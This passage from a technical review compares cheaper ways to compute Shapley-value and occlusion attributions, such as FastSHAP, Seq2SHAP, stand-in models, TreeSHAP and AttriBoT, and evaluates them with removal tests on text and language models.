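Here $x$ is a training input, $y$ is a class, $\phi_i$ is the explainer's score for unit $i$, and $\theta$ is the explainer's weights. At each step, the program draws an input, samples a few coalitions with KernelSHAP's probabilities, and runs the model on them. It then adjusts $\theta$ so that the scores of the units present add up more closely to the change in output. A few coalitions cannot determine the scores for one input, but the explainer can learn from many similar inputs. If there is enough data, the network is flexible enough, and the scores add up to the right total, the lowest possible loss gives exact Shapley values.

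During this training, FastSHAP by default calls a surrogate instead of the original model. The surrogate is a copy trained to reproduce the original's outputs when parts of the input are masked, so each coalition takes one call instead of an average over background rows. The surrogate also changes what the scores mean, because it responds to the information that the remaining features carry. A column that the original model ignores can therefore receive a non-zero score if it is correlated with a column the model uses.

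Jethani and colleagues checked the scores on tables of census records, news articles and company bankruptcies, with 12 to 96 columns. They ran KernelSHAP until it converged and treated the results as the true values. The original KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 calls per row to get as close to these values as FastSHAP did in one pass, and the paired version needed 250 to 1,000. On a fourth table, FastSHAP kept a similar advantage with three replacement rules.

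They could not make this check on images because computing the true values for 196 regions was infeasible. They used removal tests instead, and the results conflict. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, deleting the regions that FastSHAP scored highest reduced average accuracy to 0.42, compared with 0.54 for KernelSHAP with the same surrogate. But when they kept only the highest-scored regions, accuracy averaged 0.78 with FastSHAP and 0.86 with KernelSHAP. Two accurate estimates of the same Shapley values would have given the same results, so at least one of the methods was inaccurate. KernelSHAP ran with the SHAP library's default settings, about 12 calls per region, and its maps looked noisy.

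Training FastSHAP's explainer and surrogate took 694 minutes on CIFAR-10. FastSHAP then explained 1,000 images in about two seconds, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes, so FastSHAP takes less total time, including training, after about 1,530 images. On Imagenette, a smaller set of larger photographs, training took 146 minutes and KernelSHAP took 1,090 minutes per 1,000 images, so FastSHAP takes less total time after about 135 images. Occlusion needs 197 calls for 196 regions, compared with KernelSHAP's 2,440. If time is proportional to calls, FastSHAP would take less total time than occlusion only after about 19,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 1,700 on Imagenette.

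A trained explainer works only for one model and one replacement rule, so updating the model means retraining the explainer. Its errors on unusual inputs are also hard to detect, even when its scores add up to the right total.

Other researchers have changed what the network learns from. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an explainer for text classifiers that learns directly from Shapley estimates computed in advance. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) build the scores into the predictor. Their network, ViaSHAP, outputs a score for each feature and adds the scores to make its prediction. They report more accurate scores than FastSHAP's on tables and images. However, ViaSHAP has to replace an existing model and cannot explain it.

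### Trained explainers for vision-language models

Vision-language models sometimes ignore the image when answering questions about it. Shown green bananas and asked their colour, a model may answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) use Shapley values to measure this. The units are the tokens of the question and blocks of the image. The value function is how far a coalition of these units moves the model's answer towards the one it would give from the text alone. A summary score combines the average for the text with the average for the image.

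Training FastSHAP requires calling the model at every step, which would take too much computation for a model with several billion parameters. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues therefore ran the model on 512 coalitions for each training example and stored the results. They computed a rough KernelSHAP estimate from each example's results and trained an explainer, Seq2SHAP, to reproduce these estimates. To explain a new answer, Seq2SHAP needs only two calls to the large model and one pass through the small explainer. It also uses activations from the model's middle layer, so it cannot explain a closed model.

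Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per example, 187 times faster than KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. The two methods' summary scores correlated at 0.989 on 64 examples from one benchmark and 0.991 on 84 from another. The scores of individual tokens could still be inaccurate, because errors can cancel when they are averaged over all the text or the whole image. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues checked whether tokens with almost no effect received small scores, and Seq2SHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP. They did not report how closely the two methods agreed token by token.

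Computing the stored results for about 9,760 training examples took about 5 million calls. KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions would use that many calls in about 3,300 explanations, so Seq2SHAP saves calls only after that point. With only 200 coalitions, KernelSHAP would take about 25,000 explanations to use as many calls, and its correlations with the same reference were 0.994 and 0.996, slightly better than Seq2SHAP's. A search for better prompts, which scored 38 candidates for each of 374 questions, needed only about 14,200 explanations. KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions could have done the whole search in 2.8 million calls.

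Occlusion would be fast here too. One set of 32 examples averaged 25 units, so occlusion would need about 26 calls per example. At the speed recorded for KernelSHAP, those calls would take 0.4 seconds, and occlusion would require no training.

### Explaining a cheaper model

A user can also run LIME or KernelSHAP unchanged on a cheaper model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, tested this with 12 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and small open models from the Qwen family. They used 1,000 altered copies of the prompt per explanation, so explaining 50 prompts with GPT-4o takes 50,000 calls and, by their estimate, costs more than $100. A small stand-in model can run on a single consumer graphics card.

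Similar models do not always behave alike, so they screen each stand-in in two steps. The first step tests it on a sample of inputs from the task. Let $q$ be the fidelity of an explanation, meaning how often its linear formula correctly predicts the expensive model's answers on altered inputs. For each sampled input $k$, they compute

$$\Delta_k = q_{\text{stand-in}}(k) - 0.9\,q_{\text{own}}(k)$$

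where "own" refers to an explanation made by running the expensive model itself. They keep sampling until a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean of $\Delta_k$ lies entirely above or below zero, up to a maximum of 50 inputs. The stand-in passes only if the interval is above zero. Before explaining each new input, they also check that the two models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they explain the expensive model directly.

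Liu and colleagues report over 90 per cent fidelity and a 90.5 per cent lower cost for GPT-4o. The fidelity figure is relative to that of GPT-4o's own explanations. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, LIME's formulas from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters predicted 80.8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers on altered inputs, which is 92 per cent of the 88.0 per cent achieved by GPT-4o's own formulas. The 90.5 per cent saving matches their results when the best stand-in runs locally and its computation counts as free. If the user pays for calls to that stand-in, the average saving falls to about 87 per cent. With a free stand-in, costs fell 14-fold on film-review sentences but less than 6-fold on MMLU. Even a free stand-in cannot reduce the cost of screening or of inputs on which the models disagree.

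High fidelity shows that a formula from one model can predict another model's answers on altered inputs, but not that the same words get high scores for both models. If GPT-4o keeps its original answer on 85 per cent of the altered copies, a formula that always predicts this answer would reach 85 per cent fidelity without any information about which words matter.

*Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives another reason for caution, because some stand-ins did better than the target model's own explanations. In a removal test on generated answers, scores from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model explained GPT-4o 12.5 per cent better than GPT-4o's own scores did. The small model can hardly contain more information about GPT-4o than GPT-4o does, so either GPT-4o's own scores were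 noisy or the test mainly rewarded finding words that matter to almost any model. The same small model did much worse on MMLU, with a relative fidelity of 64 per cent overall and 83 per cent on the questions where the two models agreed.

In a more informative, practical test from the 2026 study, Liu and colleagues used KernelSHAP to rank the worked examples in GPT-4o's prompts, then removed the lowest-ranked ones until accuracy fell below 90 per cent of its original level. Across eight tasks, they could remove an average of 46 per cent of the examples at random, 55 per cent using the stand-in's scores and 60 per cent using GPT-4o's own. The stand-in achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own scores did. That is useful for the price, but the stand-in's scores missed some information specific to GPT-4o.

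### Scoring larger units first

Coarse-to-fine scoring reduces the number of units to score. The program first scores large units, such as paragraphs, then divides only the highest-scored ones into smaller units, such as sentences. Two methods for explaining language models covered in later sections, MExGen and TracLLM, also narrow down the input in stages.

Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. Scoring every sentence by occlusion takes 100 calls, plus one on the full document. Scoring the ten paragraphs first, and then the 20 sentences in the two highest-scoring paragraphs, takes only 30 calls, plus two on unaltered text. The last 20 calls are also shorter because the program has discarded the other eight paragraphs. Excluding the calls on unaltered text, the model processes 1,280 sentences instead of 9,900, a 7.7-fold reduction.

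Whether two rounds reduce KernelSHAP's calls depends on how the user sets the budget. At ten calls per unit, the total falls from 1,000 calls to 300. With the SHAP library's automatic setting, it rises from 2,248 to 3,112, because most of the library's budget does not depend on the number of units. However, the scores of the ten paragraphs are then exact, since the library can run all 1,024 coalitions. LIME's default budget is fixed, so two rounds double the calls, and they save calls only if the user lowers the budget to suit the smaller number of units.

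Coarse-to-fine scoring works only if important sentences are in paragraphs with high scores. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tested this on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They removed each paragraph from the input of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the effect with the summed effects of removing that paragraph's sentences one at a time. The correlation between the two was 0.97.

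The paragraph scores can still miss important text. If two paragraphs contain the answer, occlusion may discard both in the first round. A paragraph can also score near zero because one sentence supports the answer and another counts against it. Using Shapley values in the first round would help with the duplicated answer, but not with the sentences that cancel out.

### Exact values for tree models

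TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models made of decision trees. A row passes through each tree's yes/no splits to a leaf, which holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. If a feature is missing, TreeSHAP follows both branches at every split on that feature and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

The Shapley formula weights a coalition only by its size, so TreeSHAP does not need to list all $2^d$ coalitions. As it moves down a tree, it tracks what share of the coalitions of each size reaches each branch. It then adds the results from all the trees, which is valid because Shapley values are additive. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows that the running time grows as $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million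 basic steps, however many columns the table has. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) makes the running time linear in $D$ and still gives exact values.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) applied TreeSHAP to a 333-column dataset of kidney patients' records. They estimate that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably precise scores, and more than three years to measure the interactions between pairs of columns. TreeSHAP's scores also have no sampling error, so users don't have to check for convergence.

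This method reads every split and leaf value instead of calling the model, so it is not a black-box method. A bank's analysts can use it on their credit model, but an outsider who can only submit applications and see the results cannot. It also does not work on neural networks, which have no splits or leaves.

TreeSHAP's values are exact only for a particular value function. The version described above uses the training rows stored in the tree, while another version draws missing values from a reference dataset. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different scores whenever features are correlated. KernelSHAP with background rows estimates the second version, so more samples may not remove a disagreement with TreeSHAP's default scores.

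### Making occlusion cheaper

AttriBoT is a set of techniques for applying occlusion to the documents in a language model's prompt. The score of a sentence or paragraph is the drop in the log-probability of the model's original response when that passage is removed. Computing exact scores for 1,000 passages requires 1,001 runs of the model on a very long prompt and can take far more computation than generating the response.

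AttriBoT's first technique is to store calculations and reuse them. These language models process text from left to right, so removing the 60th sentence does not affect the calculations for the first 59. Reusing them avoids about half the computation on average, and Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured a speed-up of 1.6 times. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.

The other techniques introduce approximation errors. AttriBoT can score paragraphs before sentences, or replace the target model with a smaller one from the same family. The small model computes the probability of the large model's response with each passage removed. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. These correlations are more direct evidence for using a smaller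 model than fidelity is, because they compare the scores themselves. The small model can also shortlist passages for the large model to rescore. A shortlist of ten passages from the 8-billion-parameter model's ranking retained 85 per cent of the passages with exceptionally high exact scores.

Because each technique reduces a different part of the computation, their speedups multiply. Together they made occlusion more than 300 times faster on question-answering data. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel compared the results with exact occlusion scores from the large model, measuring how high the most important passages ranked. AttriBoT came closer to the exact ranking than the earlier methods they tested. One of those methods, ContextCite, fits a linear formula to the outputs on many altered prompts, much as LIME does. It needed far more computation to come equally close, but the comparison favours AttriBoT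 because ContextCite was not designed to estimate occlusion scores.

With very long prompts, making a separate call for every passage takes a lot of compute, even if each call takes little. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate most of the scores together. They give each unit a weight $w_i$ that runs from 0, when the unit is fully present, to 1, when it is removed. Values in between reduce the unit's share in the model's attention calculation. The gradient at the full prompt gives the slope of the output for every unit at once. If the output changed linearly with $w_i$, the slope would give the exact effect of removing the unit.

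The output usually follows a curve, so the slope needs correcting. Let $T$ be half the matrix of second derivatives. The main correction for unit $i$ is the diagonal entry $T_{ii}$, but computing all of $T$ is too expensive for a long prompt. The program instead draws a vector $g$ of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It can compute the product $Tg$ for roughly the price of a few gradients. Then

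$$g_i\,(Tg)_i = T_{ii}\,g_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} T_{ij}\,g_i g_j$$

Over many draws, the first term on the right averages to $T_{ii}$ and the others average to zero, so one random vector gives a noisy estimate for every unit at once. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers to extend the same idea to higher-order corrections.

The noise in a unit's estimate comes from its interactions with other units. They assume that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, which limits the total interaction however long the prompt is. Only a few units can then have very noisy estimates, and the algorithm removes each of those in a separate call to get its exact score. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of evaluations grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on $d$. They also prove that no method using the same kind of information can improve on this by more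 than a constant factor.

If that constant were 1, reaching an error of 0.01 would take about 215 evaluations, whether the prompt had 1,000 units or 100,000. Each evaluation computes several orders of derivatives, so it takes longer than an ordinary call, and the method cannot explain a closed model. The experiment used only one prompt with 12 short passages and a model with 1 billion parameters. Liaw and colleagues measured the passage containing the answer exactly and estimated the other 11 from eight random vectors, repeating this 128 times. The higher-order terms did shrink, as the theory requires, but Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that removing each of the 12 passages might have been faster.

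### Comparing the savings

The reported reductions in compute are hard to compare because some leave out set-up. The table shows the factor by which each version reduces compute relative to the method it replaces. For the trained explainers, this includes the compute used for training, spread over 10,000 explanations.

| Cheaper version | Method it replaces | Saving | Check against high-budget scores |
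|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | KernelSHAP, 2,440 calls | 6.5 times | Only on tables, where it was close |
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | KernelSHAP, 2,440 calls | 74 times | Only on tables, where it was close |
| Seq2SHAP | KernelSHAP, 1,500 calls | 3 times | Summary score only |
| Free local stand-in for GPT-4o | LIME or KernelSHAP, 1,000 calls | About 10 times | Predicted answers, not scores |
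| Paragraphs before sentences, example above | Occlusion, 101 calls | About 7 times | Paragraph scores against summed sentence scores |
| AttriBoT, stored results only | Occlusion | 1.6 times | Same scores, apart from rounding |
| AttriBoT, combined techniques | Occlusion | Over 300 times | Ranking of the most important passages |
| Sketched occlusion | Occlusion | Not measured | One prompt with 12 passages |

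TreeSHAP is not in the table because it makes no model calls, and its scores are exact for the value function it uses.

Even after a large saving, LIME or KernelSHAP can still cost more than ordinary occlusion. On film-review sentences, the free stand-in model reduced the cost of explaining GPT-4o 14-fold, from 1,000 calls to the equivalent of about 71. Occlusion needs 21 calls for a 20-word sentence, and because it calls GPT-4o itself, it doesn't rely on another model behaving the same way.

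## Removal experiments on text and language models

Occlusion usually takes far fewer model calls than LIME or KernelSHAP, but this matters little if its scores are much less faithful. For text, researchers often check faithfulness with removal tests, which delete or keep the words that an explanation scores highest and measure how much the model's output changes. An audit from November 2026 ran all three methods on the same decisions. LIME and KernelSHAP did better than occlusion on most measures but used many more model calls. KernelSHAP's advantage was largest when several words could provide the same evidence.

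### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ units with the highest scores, and let $v$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text. Then

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k)\bigr]$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\bigl[v(N) - v(T_k)\bigr]$$

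where $K$ is a list of cut-offs. For example, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in confidence when the top units disappear, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when only the top units remain, so lower is better. It can fall below zero, because a model is sometimes more confident about a few telling words than about the whole text.

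Both measures use only the order of the scores, so an explanation whose scores are all ten times too large gets the same result as one with exact scores.

The choice of cut-offs can determine which order scores better. In the four-word text used earlier, the model outputs 0.8, with 0.6 coming from the presence of at least one of A, B and C, and 0.2 from D. Occlusion ranks D first, while KernelSHAP with an incomplete sample ranked A, B and C above D. At a cut-off of one word, removing D lowers the output by 0.2 and removing A changes nothing, so occlusion's order scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only D lowers the output by 0.6 and keeping only A lowers it by 0.2, so KernelSHAP's order scores better on sufficiency. At a cut-off of three words, both results are reversed. Averaged over cut-offs of one, two and three words, the two orders tie at 0.2 on both measures.

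No order of these four words is best on both measures. The order A, D, B, C has the best possible sufficiency, 0.07, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.13.

Some researchers instead remove or add units one at a time and report the area under the resulting confidence curve. A good result is a small area for deletion, meaning confidence fell early, or a large area for insertion, meaning confidence rose early.

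### LIME against random search

Hase and colleagues compared LIME with integrated gradients and with several methods that search directly for a good set of tokens, but did not include occlusion or KernelSHAP. Every method had the same budget, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with ten random seeds on each of six classification datasets, and explained 500 texts from each. The table gives results for five of the datasets, in percentage points.

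| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Integrated gradients | Random search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Integrated gradients | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | 43.8 | −1.5 | 82.2 | 34.0 | 87.4 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 | 52.0 | 16.8 | 55.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | 1.2 | −17.1 | 47.6 | 26.5 | 42.8 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | 9.7 | −1.5 | 33.9 | 17.8 | 32.5 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | 13.2 | −7.4 | 39.8 | 15.5 | 35.3 |

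LIME beat integrated gradients on both measures in every row. It did so again on a second set of models, which Hase and colleagues trained on partly masked texts so that altered inputs would be more like their training data. But random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons across the two sets of models.

Random search draws random sets of tokens of the permitted size, runs the model on each, and keeps the set with the best result. It therefore directly optimises the result that the test measures, so its success is only weak evidence against LIME. It can also pick a different set for each cut-off, while LIME has to use one ranking for all of them. Short texts have few sets to try, since a text of 20 tokens has only 190 pairs and 4,845 sets of four.

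Given these advantages, LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in seven of ten comparisons. Two of its three losses were on SNLI, which has the shortest texts of the five datasets. In a long document, random search tries a negligible share of the possible token sets, while LIME's regression uses every sample to estimate the effect of every token. LIME did less well on sufficiency, probably because it gives most weight to copies close to the full text, while sufficiency tests texts that have lost at least half their tokens.

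One of the search methods builds on LIME, using a quarter of the budget to compute LIME scores and the rest to test sets of high-scoring tokens. It had better sufficiency than plain LIME in eight of ten comparisons, but lower comprehensiveness in eight of ten. The extra search therefore helps a user who wants a few words that preserve the prediction on their own, but not one who wants all the evidence behind it.

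### Occlusion against gradients

Madsen and colleagues tested occlusion, but not LIME or KernelSHAP, on RoBERTa models they had fine-tuned on partly masked text. As in their retraining test, they masked the highest-scored tokens in rounds and rescored the tokens after each round. They measured faithfulness as the area between the performance curve and the curve for random masking.

The experiments covered nine sets of importance scores on 16 datasets, with two model sizes and five random seeds. Masking-based scores outperformed gradient-based ones very consistently across datasets. The compute budgets were unequal, because occlusion calls the model once per token in every round, while a plain gradient takes one backward pass.

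Some of the nine differed only in whether they kept the sign of the scores. Suppose a model calls a review positive despite the word "dull". Ranking by signed score places "dull" last because its score is negative, but ranking by absolute score may place it near the top, and masking it would then make the model more confident instead of less. Researchers often don't state which version they used, so two papers reporting results for "occlusion" may have tested different rankings.

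Hase and colleagues found LIME more faithful than integrated gradients, and Madsen and colleagues found occlusion generally more faithful than gradient methods. These results suggest that removing tokens gives more faithful explanations than using gradients. However, the two studies used different models and tests, so their results can't be compared to determine whether LIME is more faithful than occlusion.

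### Summaries and answers

To explain a summary, an analyst must first turn its text into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. If the model's probabilities are available, the analyst can average the log-probabilities of the original summary's tokens. If the model returns only text, the analyst can measure how similar the new summary is to the original.

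The choice of measure greatly affects the scores. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the ranking from log-probabilities had a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the rankings from the five text-based measures. Two analysts who ran the same method on the same summary but used different measures could disagree about which sentences mattered.

The MExGen framework scores sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words. It can use occlusion or either of two methods that adapt LIME and Shapley values to expensive models. C-LIME makes several times as many altered copies as there are units (the MExGen paper suggests five or ten times) and removes only a few units from each copy. L-SHAP estimates a unit's Shapley value from coalitions that change only its neighbourhood, so it also removes only a few units at once.

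Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these methods with PartitionSHAP, which divides the text into spans and gives every token in a span the same score. They did not include KernelSHAP itself. They gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls as C-LIME and L-SHAP. Occlusion received the fewest calls, and C-LIME makes about five times as many when it uses five copies per unit.

The test removes up to 20 per cent of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and records the area under the curve of the change in output. It works like comprehensiveness with many small cut-offs, and higher values are better. Values can be compared within a row but not always between rows, because the output measure depends on the model.

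| Dataset and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Occlusion | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
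| SQuAD answers, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD answers, Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

Occlusion was on average about 4 per cent below the better of C-LIME and L-SHAP, and it beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. For most users, that difference would hardly justify five times as many calls.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how much text the test removes, so stopping earlier or later could have changed the winner. In the one row that PartitionSHAP won, the MExGen methods were ahead for the first 5 per cent of tokens. For answers by Flan-T5-Large, the MExGen methods had the larger total area but led only until the test had removed 8 to 13 per cent of tokens.

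On DistilBART's XSUM summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared C-LIME with the LIME in Captum, using the same units and the same number of calls, and C-LIME was clearly better. Its advantage probably comes from removing fewer units at once, which keeps its samples close to the original document. The test also stays close to the original, removing at most a fifth of the text, so ordinary LIME might do better in a test that removed most of the document.

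Users of closed models can also ask the model which parts of the document it relied on. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on XSUM with Granite 3.3, which has 8 billion parameters. The model's own ranking scored 9.5, compared with 18.9 for occlusion based on log-probabilities. The ranking from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, matched occlusion on CNN/Daily Mail. Both scored 13.5, slightly below C-LIME's 14.1. The DeepSeek-V3 comparisons used text similarity as the output because log-probabilities were not reliably available.

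In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought that C-LIME explained the model better than L-SHAP did, although the two methods had nearly the same areas in the removal test. The participants could not see inside the model, so their answers are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Retrieved documents

With only a few units, LIME and KernelSHAP can run the model on almost every coalition, and they hardly differ. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, found this in systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model to write an answer. They scored five documents for each of 200 search queries.

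The test masks the documents from most to least important, then from least to most. A faithful ranking makes the output change early in the first pass and late in the second, so the area between the two curves is large. A random ranking scores about 0, and the theoretical maximum is 1.

| Coalitions | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
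| 25 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The budgets are equal in every row, and the differences are well within the confidence intervals. Exact Shapley values also score 0.72. Five documents form only 32 coalitions, so ten samples cover almost a third of them.

Randl and colleagues propose a version of KernelSHAP that fits many regressions to subsets of the same outputs and averages them. With enough regressions, it came significantly closer to the exact Shapley values than ordinary KernelSHAP did, but its removal scores were the same. The removal test uses only how a method ranks the five documents. Randl and colleagues also found that the language models tended to rely on a few documents and largely ignore the rest, so even rough estimates can probably rank the important ones first.

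ContextCite, the LIME-like method for prompts mentioned earlier, scored only 0.38. But the test requires a separate score for each token of the answer, and ContextCite scores the answer as a whole, so the result is weak evidence about the underlying regression.

Randl and colleagues did not test occlusion, which would have needed only six calls. Occlusion might do worse than LIME on real searches, because documents retrieved for the same query often repeat one another.

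They also explained the retrieval models, which choose the documents. Here integrated gradients scored 0.50 and 0.73 on the two models, ahead of LIME at 0.49 and 0.69 and KernelSHAP at 0.48 and 0.69. This appears to contradict the results from Hase and colleagues, but the two studies started integrated gradients from different empty inputs. Hase and colleagues filled theirs with mask tokens, while Randl and colleagues tried four fillings and kept the one that did best on this test, the token for unknown words. With mask tokens, integrated gradients scored 0.46 and 0.61 in their test, below LIME on both models.

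The methods used different amounts of computation on the retrieval models. Integrated gradients used 100 gradients per text, or about 300 model calls if a gradient counts as three. LIME and KernelSHAP used ten calls per unit, up to 630 calls, and had to score groups of tokens in longer texts.

### All three methods on the same decisions

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) ran occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP on typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One run takes a fraction of a second on most of them, and repeated runs give identical outputs, so running hundreds of coalitions per text is practical.

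The 100 test inputs were 60 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 40 artificial notes about emergency patients. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI, annotators highlighted the important words. Each input came with a three-way question and a yes/no question. For example, the model had to choose one of three urgency levels for a patient and separately predict whether the patient needed immediate care. The results below are for Tev1, a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

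| Input and question | Measure | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three-way | Comprehensiveness | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.260 | 0.528 |
| e-SNLI, yes/no | Comprehensiveness | 0.466 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.156 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.343 |
| Patient notes, three-way | Comprehensiveness | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.056 |
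| | Sufficiency | 0.059 | −0.022 | −0.065 | 0.393 |
| Patient notes, yes/no | Comprehensiveness | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.052 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.013 | −0.096 | −0.108 | 0.366 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness in all four settings, and KernelSHAP has the best sufficiency. Occlusion has the lowest comprehensiveness every time, but it achieves 75 to 92 per cent of LIME's improvement over a random order. Across six decision models, KernelSHAP was clearly better than occlusion on comprehensiveness and deletion area.

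LIME and KernelSHAP each used 512 coalitions, while occlusion called the model once per word and once on the full text. For a 40-word note, occlusion needed 41 calls, about a twelfth as many as either of the other methods.

The e-SNLI results do not fully support Delaunay's conclusion that LIME and KernelSHAP consistently beat occlusion, including on sufficiency. On both e-SNLI questions, occlusion has better sufficiency than LIME, by 0.012 and 0.015. It also has the largest insertion area of the three methods, 0.790 on the three-way question compared with 0.774 for KernelSHAP and 0.746 for LIME. The differences are small, but they show that occlusion is good at finding the few words that restore a prediction.

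Even this finding depends on the replacement rule, since the results above come from deleting words. When Delaunay tested the same rankings by replacing words with a mask token, occlusion had the worst sufficiency of the three in all four settings, and KernelSHAP overtook LIME on comprehensiveness for both three-way questions. The mask token is unfamiliar to most of these models, and unfamiliar inputs can distort removal scores.

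Some of the differences between LIME and KernelSHAP may be sampling noise. On ten inputs, Delaunay compared rankings from smaller budgets with rankings from 1,024 coalitions. For the three-way question, the rank correlation was 0.84 for KernelSHAP and 0.79 for LIME at 512 coalitions, but only 0.67 and 0.62 at 128. The order of the less important words was therefore still changing at the budget used in the test.

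Delaunay also ran KernelSHAP on log-odds instead of probabilities. Log-odds keep changing when a probability is already close to 1, so they might reveal effects that are hard to see in the probability. Comprehensiveness was only 0.001 to 0.014 lower than with probabilities on the six models. The largest drop on Tev1 was from 0.563 to 0.497, on the e-SNLI yes/no question.

Judging the methods by human highlights would have reversed the ranking. On the three-way e-SNLI question, annotators had highlighted 59 per cent of occlusion's top words, compared with 57.5 per cent of LIME's and 56.5 per cent of KernelSHAP's. In the patient notes, occlusion also chose more words from the sentences that contained the relevant symptoms. Its explanations look slightly more sensible, although removing its top words changes the model's output less than removing those chosen by the other two methods.

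### When words can replace one another

Occlusion works poorly on one of the patient notes, which describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. A larger version of Tev1 gives a 0.987 probability that he needs immediate care. Either symptom is enough for the model to give a high probability, so removing any single word lowers it by less than 0.01. Occlusion's top five words include "glasses", from a remark about the man's reading glasses. LIME's top three are "droop", "slurred" and "sudden". KernelSHAP ranks "slurred" and "sudden" highly too, but puts "ambulance" second.

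Delaunay placed code words in routine medical notes and added a rule to the question, such as classifying the patient as needing immediate care if the note contained "saffron". Some rules applied only if the note contained one particular code word, some required two together, and others accepted any one of two or three. The table gives comprehensiveness for cases in which the model followed the rule, pooled over six models.

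| The rule applies if the note contains | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular code word | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.225 |
| Both of two code words | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.434 |
| Either of two code words | 0.512 | 0.587 | 0.742 | 0.083 |
| Any of three code words | 0.408 | 0.319 | 0.591 | 0.106 |

The methods score nearly the same when every code word is necessary. When the code words are interchangeable, KernelSHAP scores much higher than the other two, and with three such words LIME scores lower than occlusion. Even a perfect ranking scores lower on this last rule, because the rule still applies after one or two of the three code words are removed.

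With three interchangeable code words, only 49 per cent of LIME's top three words were code words, compared with 66 per cent for occlusion and 97 per cent for KernelSHAP. LIME's result matches its behaviour on the four-word text, where its default settings gave each of the three interchangeable words a score of 0.06, against a Shapley value of 0.2. In a real note, scores this small can easily be hidden by the sampling errors in the other words' scores.

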